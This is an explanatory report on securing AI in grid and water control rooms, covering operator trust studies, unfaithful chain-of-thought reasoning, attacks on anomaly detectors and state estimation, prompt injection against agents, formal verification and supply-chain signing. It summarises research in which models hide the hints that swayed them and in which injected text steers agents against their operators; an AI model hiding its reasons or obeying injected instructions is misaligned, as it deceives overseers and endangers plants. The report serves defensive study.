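The Dutch grid operator TenneT has put an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room. It forecasts overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several ways to relieve them, with evidence for and against each, so that operators compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who used the tool. Every operator completed the 11 set tasks, four of them without any help. Trust was moderate, at 69 out of 100. The ratings for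 workload and usability were excellent but came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did well on the tasks.

The study shows that experienced staff can use the tool, but not that they make better decisions with it. It didn't compare the tool with the old way of working and, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the AI never proposed a poor solution. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, looking at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping this step saves time when the advice is sound, but could lead them to miss unsound advice.

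The same gap affects AI4REALNET, a larger European project that helped fund the TenneT study and develops AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, its official progress report for the year to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 indicators, including measures of trust and workload, and 12 scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks. The report gives no results from operators.

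Tests with wrong advice matter because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In a flight-simulator experiment reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. Thapa and colleagues expect language models to worsen automation bias because the models' output is persuasive.

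Explanations can reduce automation bias or increase it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, cites earlier research that associates over-reliance with harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. In one of the cited experiments, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) had people guide a simulated military convoy with the help of a route planner that was wrong about a third of the time. People who saw the planner's reasons followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people who saw none. When the planner gave even more detail about its reasoning, automation bias rose again and performance fell.

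*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a plausible account of when explanations help. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the right exit from a maze with suggestions from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check it. The participants were not trained operators and had nothing at stake beyond a small payment, but tired control-room staff have at least as much reason to save effort. An operator can verify a warning that a pressure is above a stated limit at a glance, but 51 attribution scores don't correspond to anything an operator can look at. *WebXAII* (2025), a software tool for running such studies, uses the maze study as its model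 case.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

Language models can write fluent explanations of their answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text too, and the text may leave out what led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average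 than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator can't take an explanation's length as a sign that it is honest.

Planted hints are artificial, and the problem looks smaller without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument for each answer. This happened on 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

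The two results for the same Claude model differ so much because the studies measured different things. The hint experiment counted only cases in which something outside the question had already swayed the model. The CSIRO team's hypothetical grid assistant is in the same situation, because its advice comes from a tampered document. It might follow the document and then justify the switching action with a genuine procedure.

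Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to get the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. A long calculation of power flows is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than three sentences justifying a quick recommendation.

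These models are all several generations old, and current ones may be better or worse. An operator can repeat the hint test on its own assistant by adding a false maintenance note to the documents in a test copy. If the assistant changes its advice, the operator can check whether it mentions the note.

### Interpretable models or tested performance

Some researchers would use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Simple models also often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful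 variables.

Plants already have detectors of this kind. One type checks rules about normal behaviour, such as "no water flows through a closed valve", and the broken rule serves as the explanation. Another compares readings with equations for the physical process. Fung and colleagues point out that both require people who understand the process well and have time to write the rules or equations. Neither type replaces a language model that answers questions about manuals.

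A readable model may also fail to help operators find the fault. One detector that Fung and colleagues tested was a simple linear formula that predicts each sensor's value from its own recent values. It ranked the manipulated component first in 8% of the attacks it caught, compared with 39% for the best neural network, probably because it treated each sensor separately and so couldn't tell a manipulated sensor from the others that reacted to it.

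People also don't necessarily catch a readable model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a model with few variables were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

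The opposing view is that tested performance and clear limits matter more than explanations. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long used drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed they worked. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, apply a similar idea to infrastructure. They assess AI agents in the regulator-certified simulator tests that trainee air traffic controllers take, and expert instructors help judge them. Trainees qualify by showing an instructor that they can handle traffic safely.

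The analogy is weakest outside the tested situations. Instructors know roughly how a trainee who passes will cope with something new, because they have seen many other people do it. They lack that experience with a new AI system, which might handle a hundred scenarios and then fail the next for a reason that would not cause a human to fail. Supporters of interpretable models can fairly say that reading the model might reveal such a weakness in advance.

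Much of the disagreement depends on whether a simple model is accurate enough for the job, which a plant can test on its own data. If it is, there is little reason to prefer an opaque one. The value of an explanation also depends on how much authority the AI system has. When the system acts by itself within milliseconds, an explanation comes too late to prevent harm, so protection has to come from limits such as a fixed minimum dose or a trusted backup controller. Explanations can help most when the system only advises or waits for approval, because a person can still say no.

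### What an explanation should contain

Thapa and colleagues want each recommendation to come with its uncertainty, its source, any violated constraint and the available fallback, to help operators decide whether to trust, escalate or override it. For example, the grid assistant might advise opening a circuit breaker and include a link to a switching procedure from 2019, a note that a newer version exists, a warning that a neighbouring line would exceed its limit, and the steps for handling the problem manually.

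Most of this is easy to check, and the maze experiments suggest that ease of checking is what matters. The operator can read the procedure. Conventional software can calculate the load on the neighbouring line, so the warning doesn't depend on the AI being right or honest. A cited source can still be a decoy, as the hint experiments show, or the tampered document itself. Thapa and colleagues therefore propose that the assistant draw on authorised procedures, manuals, incident records and regulations, and flag sources that are out of date or contradict each other.

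The uncertainty estimate is harder to get right. If the assistant marks 100 recommendations as 90% certain, about 90 should be correct, and the operator needs records of past advice to check this. A manipulated system may also assign high certainty to wrong recommendations.

Thapa and colleagues present this kind of decision support as an open research problem and have not tested it on operators. A convincing trial would include wrong and tampered advice and measure how often operators reject it, with and without the four pieces of information. The fallback is the only one of the four that helps an operator who has no time to judge the advice, provided it is ready to use at that moment.

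## Attack experiments and formal verification of robustness

An explanation can help an operator reject a manipulated recommendation, but it would be safer if the manipulation did not affect the AI system's output at all. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which the output is unaffected by manipulation. Researchers have measured it by attacking systems in simulations and on testbeds. For small neural networks, they can also prove it mathematically.

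### Robustness against a stated attacker

A claim of robustness means little unless it describes the attacker. A full description covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and the changes the attacker may make. An attacker targeting the CSIRO team's hypothetical grid assistant might want it to recommend an unsafe switching action. The attacker might know which manuals the assistant consults but not which language model it uses, and might be able to rewrite a single vendor advisory.

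A white-box attacker knows the model completely, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing of its internals. Researchers use "black-box" both for attackers who can query the model and for attackers who can't, so a vendor who advertises resistance to black-box attacks could mean either kind. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) lets the black-box attacker query a forecasting model and see its answers. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, rule out queries because each one could set off the plant's alarm.

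For models that sort inputs into categories, the usual measure is robust accuracy. This is the share of test cases that the model gets right whatever the attacker does within the stated limits. Suppose the attacker can add any change δ of size at most ε. For a model *f* and *N* test inputs *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon\right]$$

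The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy. The size of δ can mean either the largest change to any one input or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so testers have to say which they used.

An attack experiment can't try every δ, and a better attack might break more cases, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A proof gives a lower limit. If a model gets 95 of 100 cases right, the best known attack breaks 30 of those, and a proof shows that 40 are robust, the model's robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%.

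The certified radius of an input is the largest distance *r* within which someone has proved that the model's answer can't change. One way to find it uses a limit on how fast the model's score can change. Suppose a detector raises the alarm when its score *s*(*x*) reaches τ, and changing the input by one unit changes the score by at most *L*. Then

$$r = \frac{|s(x)-\tau|}{L}$$

With a score of 60, an alarm threshold of 100 and *L* = 8, the radius is 5 units. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use another method, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that answer has a probability of at least *p*, which must exceed one half, the radius is

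$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *r* is about 0.58. Because *p* comes from a sample, this certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and not with certainty.

### Why a limit on pixel changes doesn't suit sensors

Much of this work began with images, where a small ε has an obvious meaning. If no pixel changes by more than 1%, a picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so the correct label stays the same.

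Physical laws link the readings in a plant. If a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and 0.1 cubic metres more water flows in than out each second, the level rises by 1 centimetre a second. Small, unrelated changes to the two flow readings and the level would usually produce a combination that can't occur. A robustness test that allows such changes will count failures on inputs that a simple consistency check would reject.

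The same limit on the size of each change excludes more dangerous ones. An attacker who has taken over one local controller can falsify its readings by any amount but may have no access to the others. Erba and colleagues therefore limit the number of sensors the attacker controls instead. The false readings must also be consistent with the genuine ones and be ready before the next measurement is due. A size limit also doesn't suit many valves and pumps, which are either on or off and can't change by 1%.

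A more suitable limit for a plant would state which devices the attacker controls, for how long, and which physical relationships the false readings must satisfy.

### NIST's classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues wrote for NIST, provides names for the different attacks. It arranges them by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The classes include:

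- evasion, which changes the inputs of a finished model so that it gives a wrong output
- data poisoning, which plants harmful examples in the training data
- privacy breaches, which extract information that the model or its owner should keep secret
- abuse, which turns a working model to the attacker's own purposes.

NIST (2025) used the same hierarchy in the previous edition. The new draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. According to NIST, the taxonomy should give future standards a common language. A common language helps an operator and a vendor agree on what a test covered, but they still have to decide how much resistance is enough.

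### False data and forecasts in power grids

The best-known attack on grid data predates the current use of AI and works against conventional statistics. Control centres can't measure everything about a grid directly, so they estimate its state, such as the voltage angle at each point, from meter readings. In a simplified linear model, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* through a matrix *H*, which describes the grid's lines and connections, plus measurement errors *e*:

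$$z = Hx + e$$

Software finds the best-fitting estimate x̂ and compares the actual readings with those the estimate implies. If the difference ‖*z* − *H*x̂‖ is above a threshold, the software reports that some readings are bad.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check can't detect false readings that fit the grid's own equations. If the falsified readings imitate a shift *c* in the grid's state, the estimate shifts by *c* too and the difference stays the same:

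$$\lVert (z+Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$$

The check therefore flags these readings exactly as often as it would have flagged the unaltered ones. The shift can be any size, because the attack avoids detection by keeping the readings consistent.

Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the grid's configuration and can alter some of the meter readings. They used five standard test grids with 9 to 300 connection points, or buses. In each grid, altering four well-chosen meters was enough to cause some undetected error. In the largest, which has 1,122 meters, altering ten was enough in most cases to distort one particular quantity. Attackers who can't choose their meters need far more. With a random 30% of the meters, they could find an undetectable change about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid.

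In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe several practical obstacles to the attack. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and outages, and normally only the control centre knows it. Many meters are inside protected substations. The linear model is less accurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect there, and experienced staff may notice that something is wrong.

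By the same algebra, an attacker can't make any undetectable change if the operator protects a set of meters that can determine the whole state by themselves. This takes at least one protected meter for each unknown quantity, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest test grid.

Machine learning adds another target, the forecasts operators use to plan. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines a model that predicts electricity prices for factories that shift their consumption to cheaper hours. Stronger attacks caused larger errors but were easier to notice. The study puts the limit for an unnoticed attack at 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no attack) to 1 (an extreme attack). This limit seems to be based on comparing plots of the altered data, so an automatic detector might catch weaker attacks or miss stronger ones.

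In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, the attacker distorts the electricity demand forecasts that the operator uses to plan how to reconnect customers after an outage. The resulting plan can be unworkable under the real demand.

### Anomaly detectors in water treatment

Most experiments on water systems target the attack detectors. Erba and colleagues tested a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when its reproduction differs too much from the actual readings. In their scenario, someone has already disturbed the physical process, and the attacker falsifies readings to hide this. They used data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore, and from a simulated water network with 43 sensors.

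In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) included a rule-based detector as a second defence. One of its 23 rules for the SWaT testbed requires an inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level drops below a certain point. They assume the attacker is an insider who knows everything about the neural-network detector but can see only whether data pass the rules.

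In the table, recall is the share of abnormal moments that the detector flags.

| Experiment | Attacker's knowledge and access | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues, WADI | White-box; 4 of 82 sensors | Recall | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Erba and colleagues, WADI | Black-box; sensors of one controller | Recall | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Erba and colleagues, simulated network | Black-box; all 43 sensors | Recall | 0.60 | 0.14 |
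| Jia and colleagues, SWaT | White-box; all readings; rules ignored | Accuracy | 89% | 29% |
| Jia and colleagues, SWaT | White-box; all readings; rules evaded too | Accuracy | 89% | 40% |

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on WADI while they disturbed the process in five ways, each lasting 1 to 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five disturbances, but none when they were concealed. The trial assumed that the attacker could alter every reading, which is generous to the attacker.

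Physical relationships did protect the plant against a cruder attack, the replay of old recordings of normal operation. On the simulated network, replaying recordings from all 43 sensors reduced the detector's recall to zero. Replaying only some of them usually triggered more alarms than no concealment, because the old readings contradicted the current ones. The attacker had to control about 40 of the 43 sensors for the attack to work.

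In the attack by Jia and colleagues that evaded both defences, recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.76, so the detector still flagged most abnormal moments. But the share of alarms that were real fell from 96% to 14%, and staff could hardly have used the real alarms among so many false ones. Changing the sensor readings by just 1% hid more abnormal moments, reducing recall to 0.53.

They then trained another model to recognise falsified data. It worked well against attacks like those in its training data but often failed against weaker ones. On SWaT, a model trained on 10% changes to sensor readings recognised such changes 99% of the time, but did no better than chance when the changes were 1%. A vendor that claims to have trained a detector on attacks should therefore say which attacks and how strong they were.

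Attackers can also make their disturbances to the process small enough to be hard to detect. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing system with industrial controllers and used a learning program to time small disturbances that spoil the product and wear out equipment. The recall of several neural-network detectors fell by 17–28% with a black-box attacker, 29–69% with a grey-box attacker and up to 99.95% with a white-box attacker. The experiment did not test rule-based detectors, which might have done better. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to work best in processes such as blending and dosing, where normal variation hides small delays.

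### Prompt injection against language-model agents

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email or a maintenance ticket, to make the model act against its operator's wishes. This is possible because the model receives its operator's instructions and outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

Researchers mostly test agents in simulated offices. AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. In its first tests, prompt injections succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and a detector for injected text reduced the success rate to 8%.

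Such figures come from a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to eight defences and succeeded more than half the time against each. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

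These attackers could make many attempts, which the owner of a live system might notice. More attempts make success much more likely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published test results from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, while the chance of at least one success was 33.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Someone who can plant text in a hundred maintenance tickets has a hundred attempts, so an operator should ask how many a vendor's test allowed.

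Newer models may resist attacks better, but attackers will adapt too. NIST (2026) reports that a mathematical proof extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI supports a security approach of continuous monitoring and updating. A plant that can install updates only during two shutdowns a year can't easily follow that approach.

Another approach is to limit what hostile text can cause if the model reads it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the steps using only the user's request. A second model extracts information from outside material but can't use tools. Conventional software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the operator's rules. The system completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

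The protection covers actions but does not ensure that what the agent reads is true. If someone has tampered with a switching procedure, a protected system can still summarise the false procedure accurately and present it to the control room, which is all the grid assistant's attacker needs.

### What formal verification proves

Defences for image classifiers went through a similar cycle some years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully or partly broke seven of nine newly published defences. A proof of robustness would end the cycle for the property it covers, because it holds against every attack within its stated limits, including those nobody has thought of.

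Formal verification checks a property for every input in a given range. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is always between 0.5 and 1.1. If an alarm requires an output of 1.2, none of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges can set it off.

Passing such ranges from layer to layer is quick, but it ignores how values depend on each other. If two neurons both output *a* and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges would compute a range of −0.2 to 0.2. After several layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything useful.

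Exact methods avoid this by considering which neurons are active. The most common type of neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Once the verifier fixes each neuron as active or inactive, the network reduces to linear equations that an optimiser can handle. But 150 neurons have 2¹⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without checking each one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

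In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied exact methods to neural networks that judge whether a power grid is operating safely. They tested the methods on grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses. For a given operating point, the method either proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of that point or finds an input that changes it.

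A later study, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020), verified neural networks of about 150 neurons that decide how much each power station should generate, on grids with up to 300 buses. The method calculated the worst possible violation of a limit, such as the capacity of a line, for any demand within a stated range. These violations were up to ten times as large as the worst that ordinary testing had found.

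Newer tools can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to one image at a time. The power-grid proofs cover a whole range of demand, which is more useful but harder to guarantee.

A proof of this kind holds only if demand stays within the stated range and the simplified equations for the grid are accurate enough. It applies only to the network that was verified, so retraining requires a new proof. It also assumes that the inputs are true. False readings of the kind that Liu and colleagues studied can lie well within the verified range, and the network will then give a correct answer for a grid state that doesn't exist.

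With language models, even stating the property to be proved is hard. Unlike "no line exceeds its capacity", "the advice is safe" isn't a formula, and the proof would have to cover any text that a manual or ticket might contain. Engineers can more easily verify the conventional software around the model, for instance by proving that it never passes on a command outside fixed limits.

### Attacks in combination

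Thapa and colleagues ask for compositional robustness, meaning safety under combined attacks. It covers data poisoning, prompt injection, model extraction (copying a model or its secrets by studying its answers), insider misuse and manipulation of the physical process. These five alone allow 26 combinations of two or more.

Some experiments cover part of this list. Erba and colleagues combined a physical disturbance with false readings, and Jia and colleagues had an insider defeat two defences at once. *Mind the Intention* (2026) combines poisoned training data with later manipulation of the model's inputs. The forecasting model behaves normally until the attacker supplies a certain pattern. In a simulated 33-bus local grid, the false forecast causes batteries to charge too little in advance, so the operator has to buy electricity at peak prices.

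None of these three experiments includes a language model, so they don't test the combination in the CSIRO team's example. Research on conventional detectors has gaps too. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), nobody had yet used the main water testbeds to study coordinated data poisoning that exploits the physical limits of the process. An earlier experiment, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), is more reassuring about poisoning alone, which failed for most of the SWaT attacks tested because the detector couldn't learn to accept a large anomaly without also raising false alarms on normal data.

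The SWaT results show why passing separate tests doesn't establish safety against a combined attack. The rules caught 88% of the falsified records when the attack wasn't designed to evade them, and the detector had a recall of 0.93 on those that got through. If the two defences failed independently, less than 1% would get past both (12% of 7%). When Jia and colleagues adapted the attack to both defences, the detector missed 24% of the abnormal moments and the rules caught none of the altered data. The percentages count slightly different things, so the comparison is rough, but this doesn't explain such a large gap. Multiplying failure rates works for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker searches for inputs on which both defences fail.

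One defence may also depend on another that the same attacker can disable. A grid operator who doubts the assistant's advice can check it against readings from the grid. The operator might pass a test in which only the advice is false, and the detector might pass a separate test in which only the readings are false. If the attacker falsifies both, the readings will seem to confirm the advice.

### What a successful attack can do to the plant

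Most of these experiments test whether an attack deceives the model, but not whether it damages the plant. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate whether their attack could break down the system. Deceiving the model doesn't necessarily cause damage, because pipes, tanks and generators respond to actual physical conditions, and an independent safety system can shut down a process regardless of the AI system's output.

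In *Mind the Intention*, the same attack on the same forecasting model has different effects depending on whether the grid operator can restrict the charging of electric cars at any time. If the operator can, the attack only makes operation more expensive. If not, too many cars charge at once and overload the local grid, and the planning software finds no workable solution.

This suggests a test that doesn't require a list of attacks. Engineers can assume that the attacker fully controls the AI system, replace its output with the worst sequence of commands that its permissions allow, and check whether the plant stays within safe limits. For the invented water plant, they would test the lowest and highest chlorine doses that the pump's own controller accepts, for as long as nobody intervenes. If the plant passes, no attack that works only through the AI system can cause the hazard.

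The result holds only if the attacker can't also reach the safety system. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware known as Triton on the safety system's controllers. A safety system that shares sensors or a network with the AI system may be similarly exposed.

Safety systems also do not prevent some kinds of harm. The disturbances in the experiment by Pasikhani and colleagues wear out equipment and spoil the product without causing any sudden dangerous reading, so a system that acts only at a preset threshold might never respond. In other cases, the attacker wants to trigger the protective action. For example, a protective relay saves a transformer by disconnecting it, which can leave customers without power. Operators therefore need to run the worst-output test for loss of service as well as for physical danger.

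## Measurements of the AI supply chain

An attacker doesn't have to reach a running AI system to make it misbehave. The harmful change can also arrive with the product, or later in an update. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system. For the grid assistant in their example, this would include:

- the training data from which a developer built the underlying language model, much of it probably from the public web
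- that underlying model, called the base model, whose developer may have no contract with the grid operator
- fine-tuning, the further training with which the vendor adapts the base model to grid work
- the manuals, tickets and advisories that the assistant retrieves
- the software libraries that load the model and connect it to other programs
- hosting, on the operator's own computers or in somebody's cloud
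- updates, which can change any of these after the operator has finished testing.

The operator usually chooses only the vendor, which makes most of the other choices and may know little about the data used to train the base model.

### How signing a model works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. With the common function SHA-256, changing one bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore detect a changed file by comparing its hash with the correct one. The correct hash must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash printed next to it.

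Digital signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps a private key for signing and gives out a public key for checking. A language model normally consists of many files, including its parameters (or weights), its vocabulary and its settings. A signature format from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all at once:

1. The publisher computes the hash *h*ᵢ of each file *f*ᵢ.
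2. It lists all the files and their hashes in a manifest *M*.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key, which produces a signature σ, and publishes σ with the model.
4. The operator computes the hashes of the files it received, *f*ᵢ′, and accepts the model only if

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key}, M, \sigma) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{SHA-256}(f_i') = h_i \text{ for every } i$$

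5. The operator also checks that the public key belongs to the publisher it expected.

The fifth step is easy to forget, but it matters because anyone can alter a model and sign it with their own key, and the altered model will pass the fourth step. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* therefore tells users to check that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity. Sigstore, a widely used signing service, also records signatures in a public log, so a publisher can notice if someone else signs in its name.

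NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a customer can confirm that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. A valid signature shows only this, and only if nobody has stolen the private key. The signature on an old version also stays valid, so an attacker could supply an outdated model with a known flaw. The signature does not show where the file came from either. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which website distributed it.

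Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signing is still necessary even if the big download sites are well protected, because a site's protection ends when the file leaves it, for example when someone copies it to another server or transfers it to an isolated network. Plants make such transfers routinely, often on portable drives. If a model is signed, staff can check its files inside the plant just before installing them.

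Signing helps much less when the vendor hosts the model. The operator never receives the files, so it has nothing to hash, and the vendor could replace the model without changing the product's name. An operator can ask for a fixed version and test it with the same questions every week, which would reveal a large change but can't prove that nothing has changed. The model's signature also doesn't cover retrieved documents, so checking it would not reveal the tampering in the CSIRO team's example.

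### What an AIBOM contains

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI" after the software bill of materials (SBOM). The list has 50 fields in seven groups. The table shows how a vendor might fill in some of them for an assistant that runs on a server in the grid operator's control centre. The product and the entries are invented.

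| Group | Example entries | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Vendor wrote and signed the list after the final build, 3 March | Shows who answers for the list and whether it is current |
| System | Version 4.2; one language model, a search index, 61 software libraries; error reports go to the vendor's cloud | Reveals an outgoing connection that the firewall has to allow or block |
| Models | Version, hash, licence; fine-tuned from a named open-weight model | Lets the operator check the files, and find them if the base model proves faulty |
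| Datasets | Fine-tuning: 40,000 maintenance tickets from three utilities; base model: unknown | Shows how much of the training data nobody has examined |
| Infrastructure | Operating system, drivers, link to a hardware list | Shows whether a newly reported flaw affects the server |
| Security | Filter for injected instructions; link to vulnerability notices | Tells staff where warnings will appear |
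| Performance | Uptime 99.9%; results of manipulation tests: withheld | Gives the buyer a question to ask before signing |

The entries "unknown" and "withheld" follow a rule in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-wrote. Anyone who leaves required information out of an SBOM must state whether they don't know it or won't disclose it. CISA requires 17 fields for all software, including AI. They cover each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, hash, licence and relationship to other components, plus information about the SBOM itself. None is specific to AI, and SBOM authors may leave out files that aren't code. A vendor could argue that model weights and training data aren't code, so an operator that wants them listed should ask for the G7 fields by name.

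Neither document is binding. The G7 group also considered a field for how much a system can decide by itself but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements. Operators therefore can't tell from the minimum elements whether a product only advises or can act alone, and have to record the authority level separately.

A signature on an AIBOM proves who wrote it but does not show that its contents are correct. CISA suggests analysing the delivered software for components that the list omits. This works for software libraries, but no comparable tool can recover a full list of training documents from a finished model.

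### What public repositories contain

Most published measurements come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. They don't show what infrastructure operators run, because operators also buy closed products and use small models trained on their own plant's data. But vendors also build on models from Hugging Face.

The simplest danger is a model file that contains malicious code. Pickle, an older file format, can include instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) reported that about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still used it. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without executable code.

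Estimates of how many files are malicious differ enormously:

- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, monitored more than 705,000 models over three months and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700.
- The security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model has its own repository, that is almost 4%, nearly 300 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found.

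Most of the gap probably comes from the word "suspicious", since a scanner may flag code that could do harm but doesn't. JFrog, a security company, reported in March 2025 that more than 96% of the models that scanners on the site had marked unsafe were false alarms, and that it had found 25 malicious models the others had missed. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has reason to find fault with the others. An operator can avoid most of the problem without any scanner by accepting only safetensors files and refusing models that must run their own code to load.

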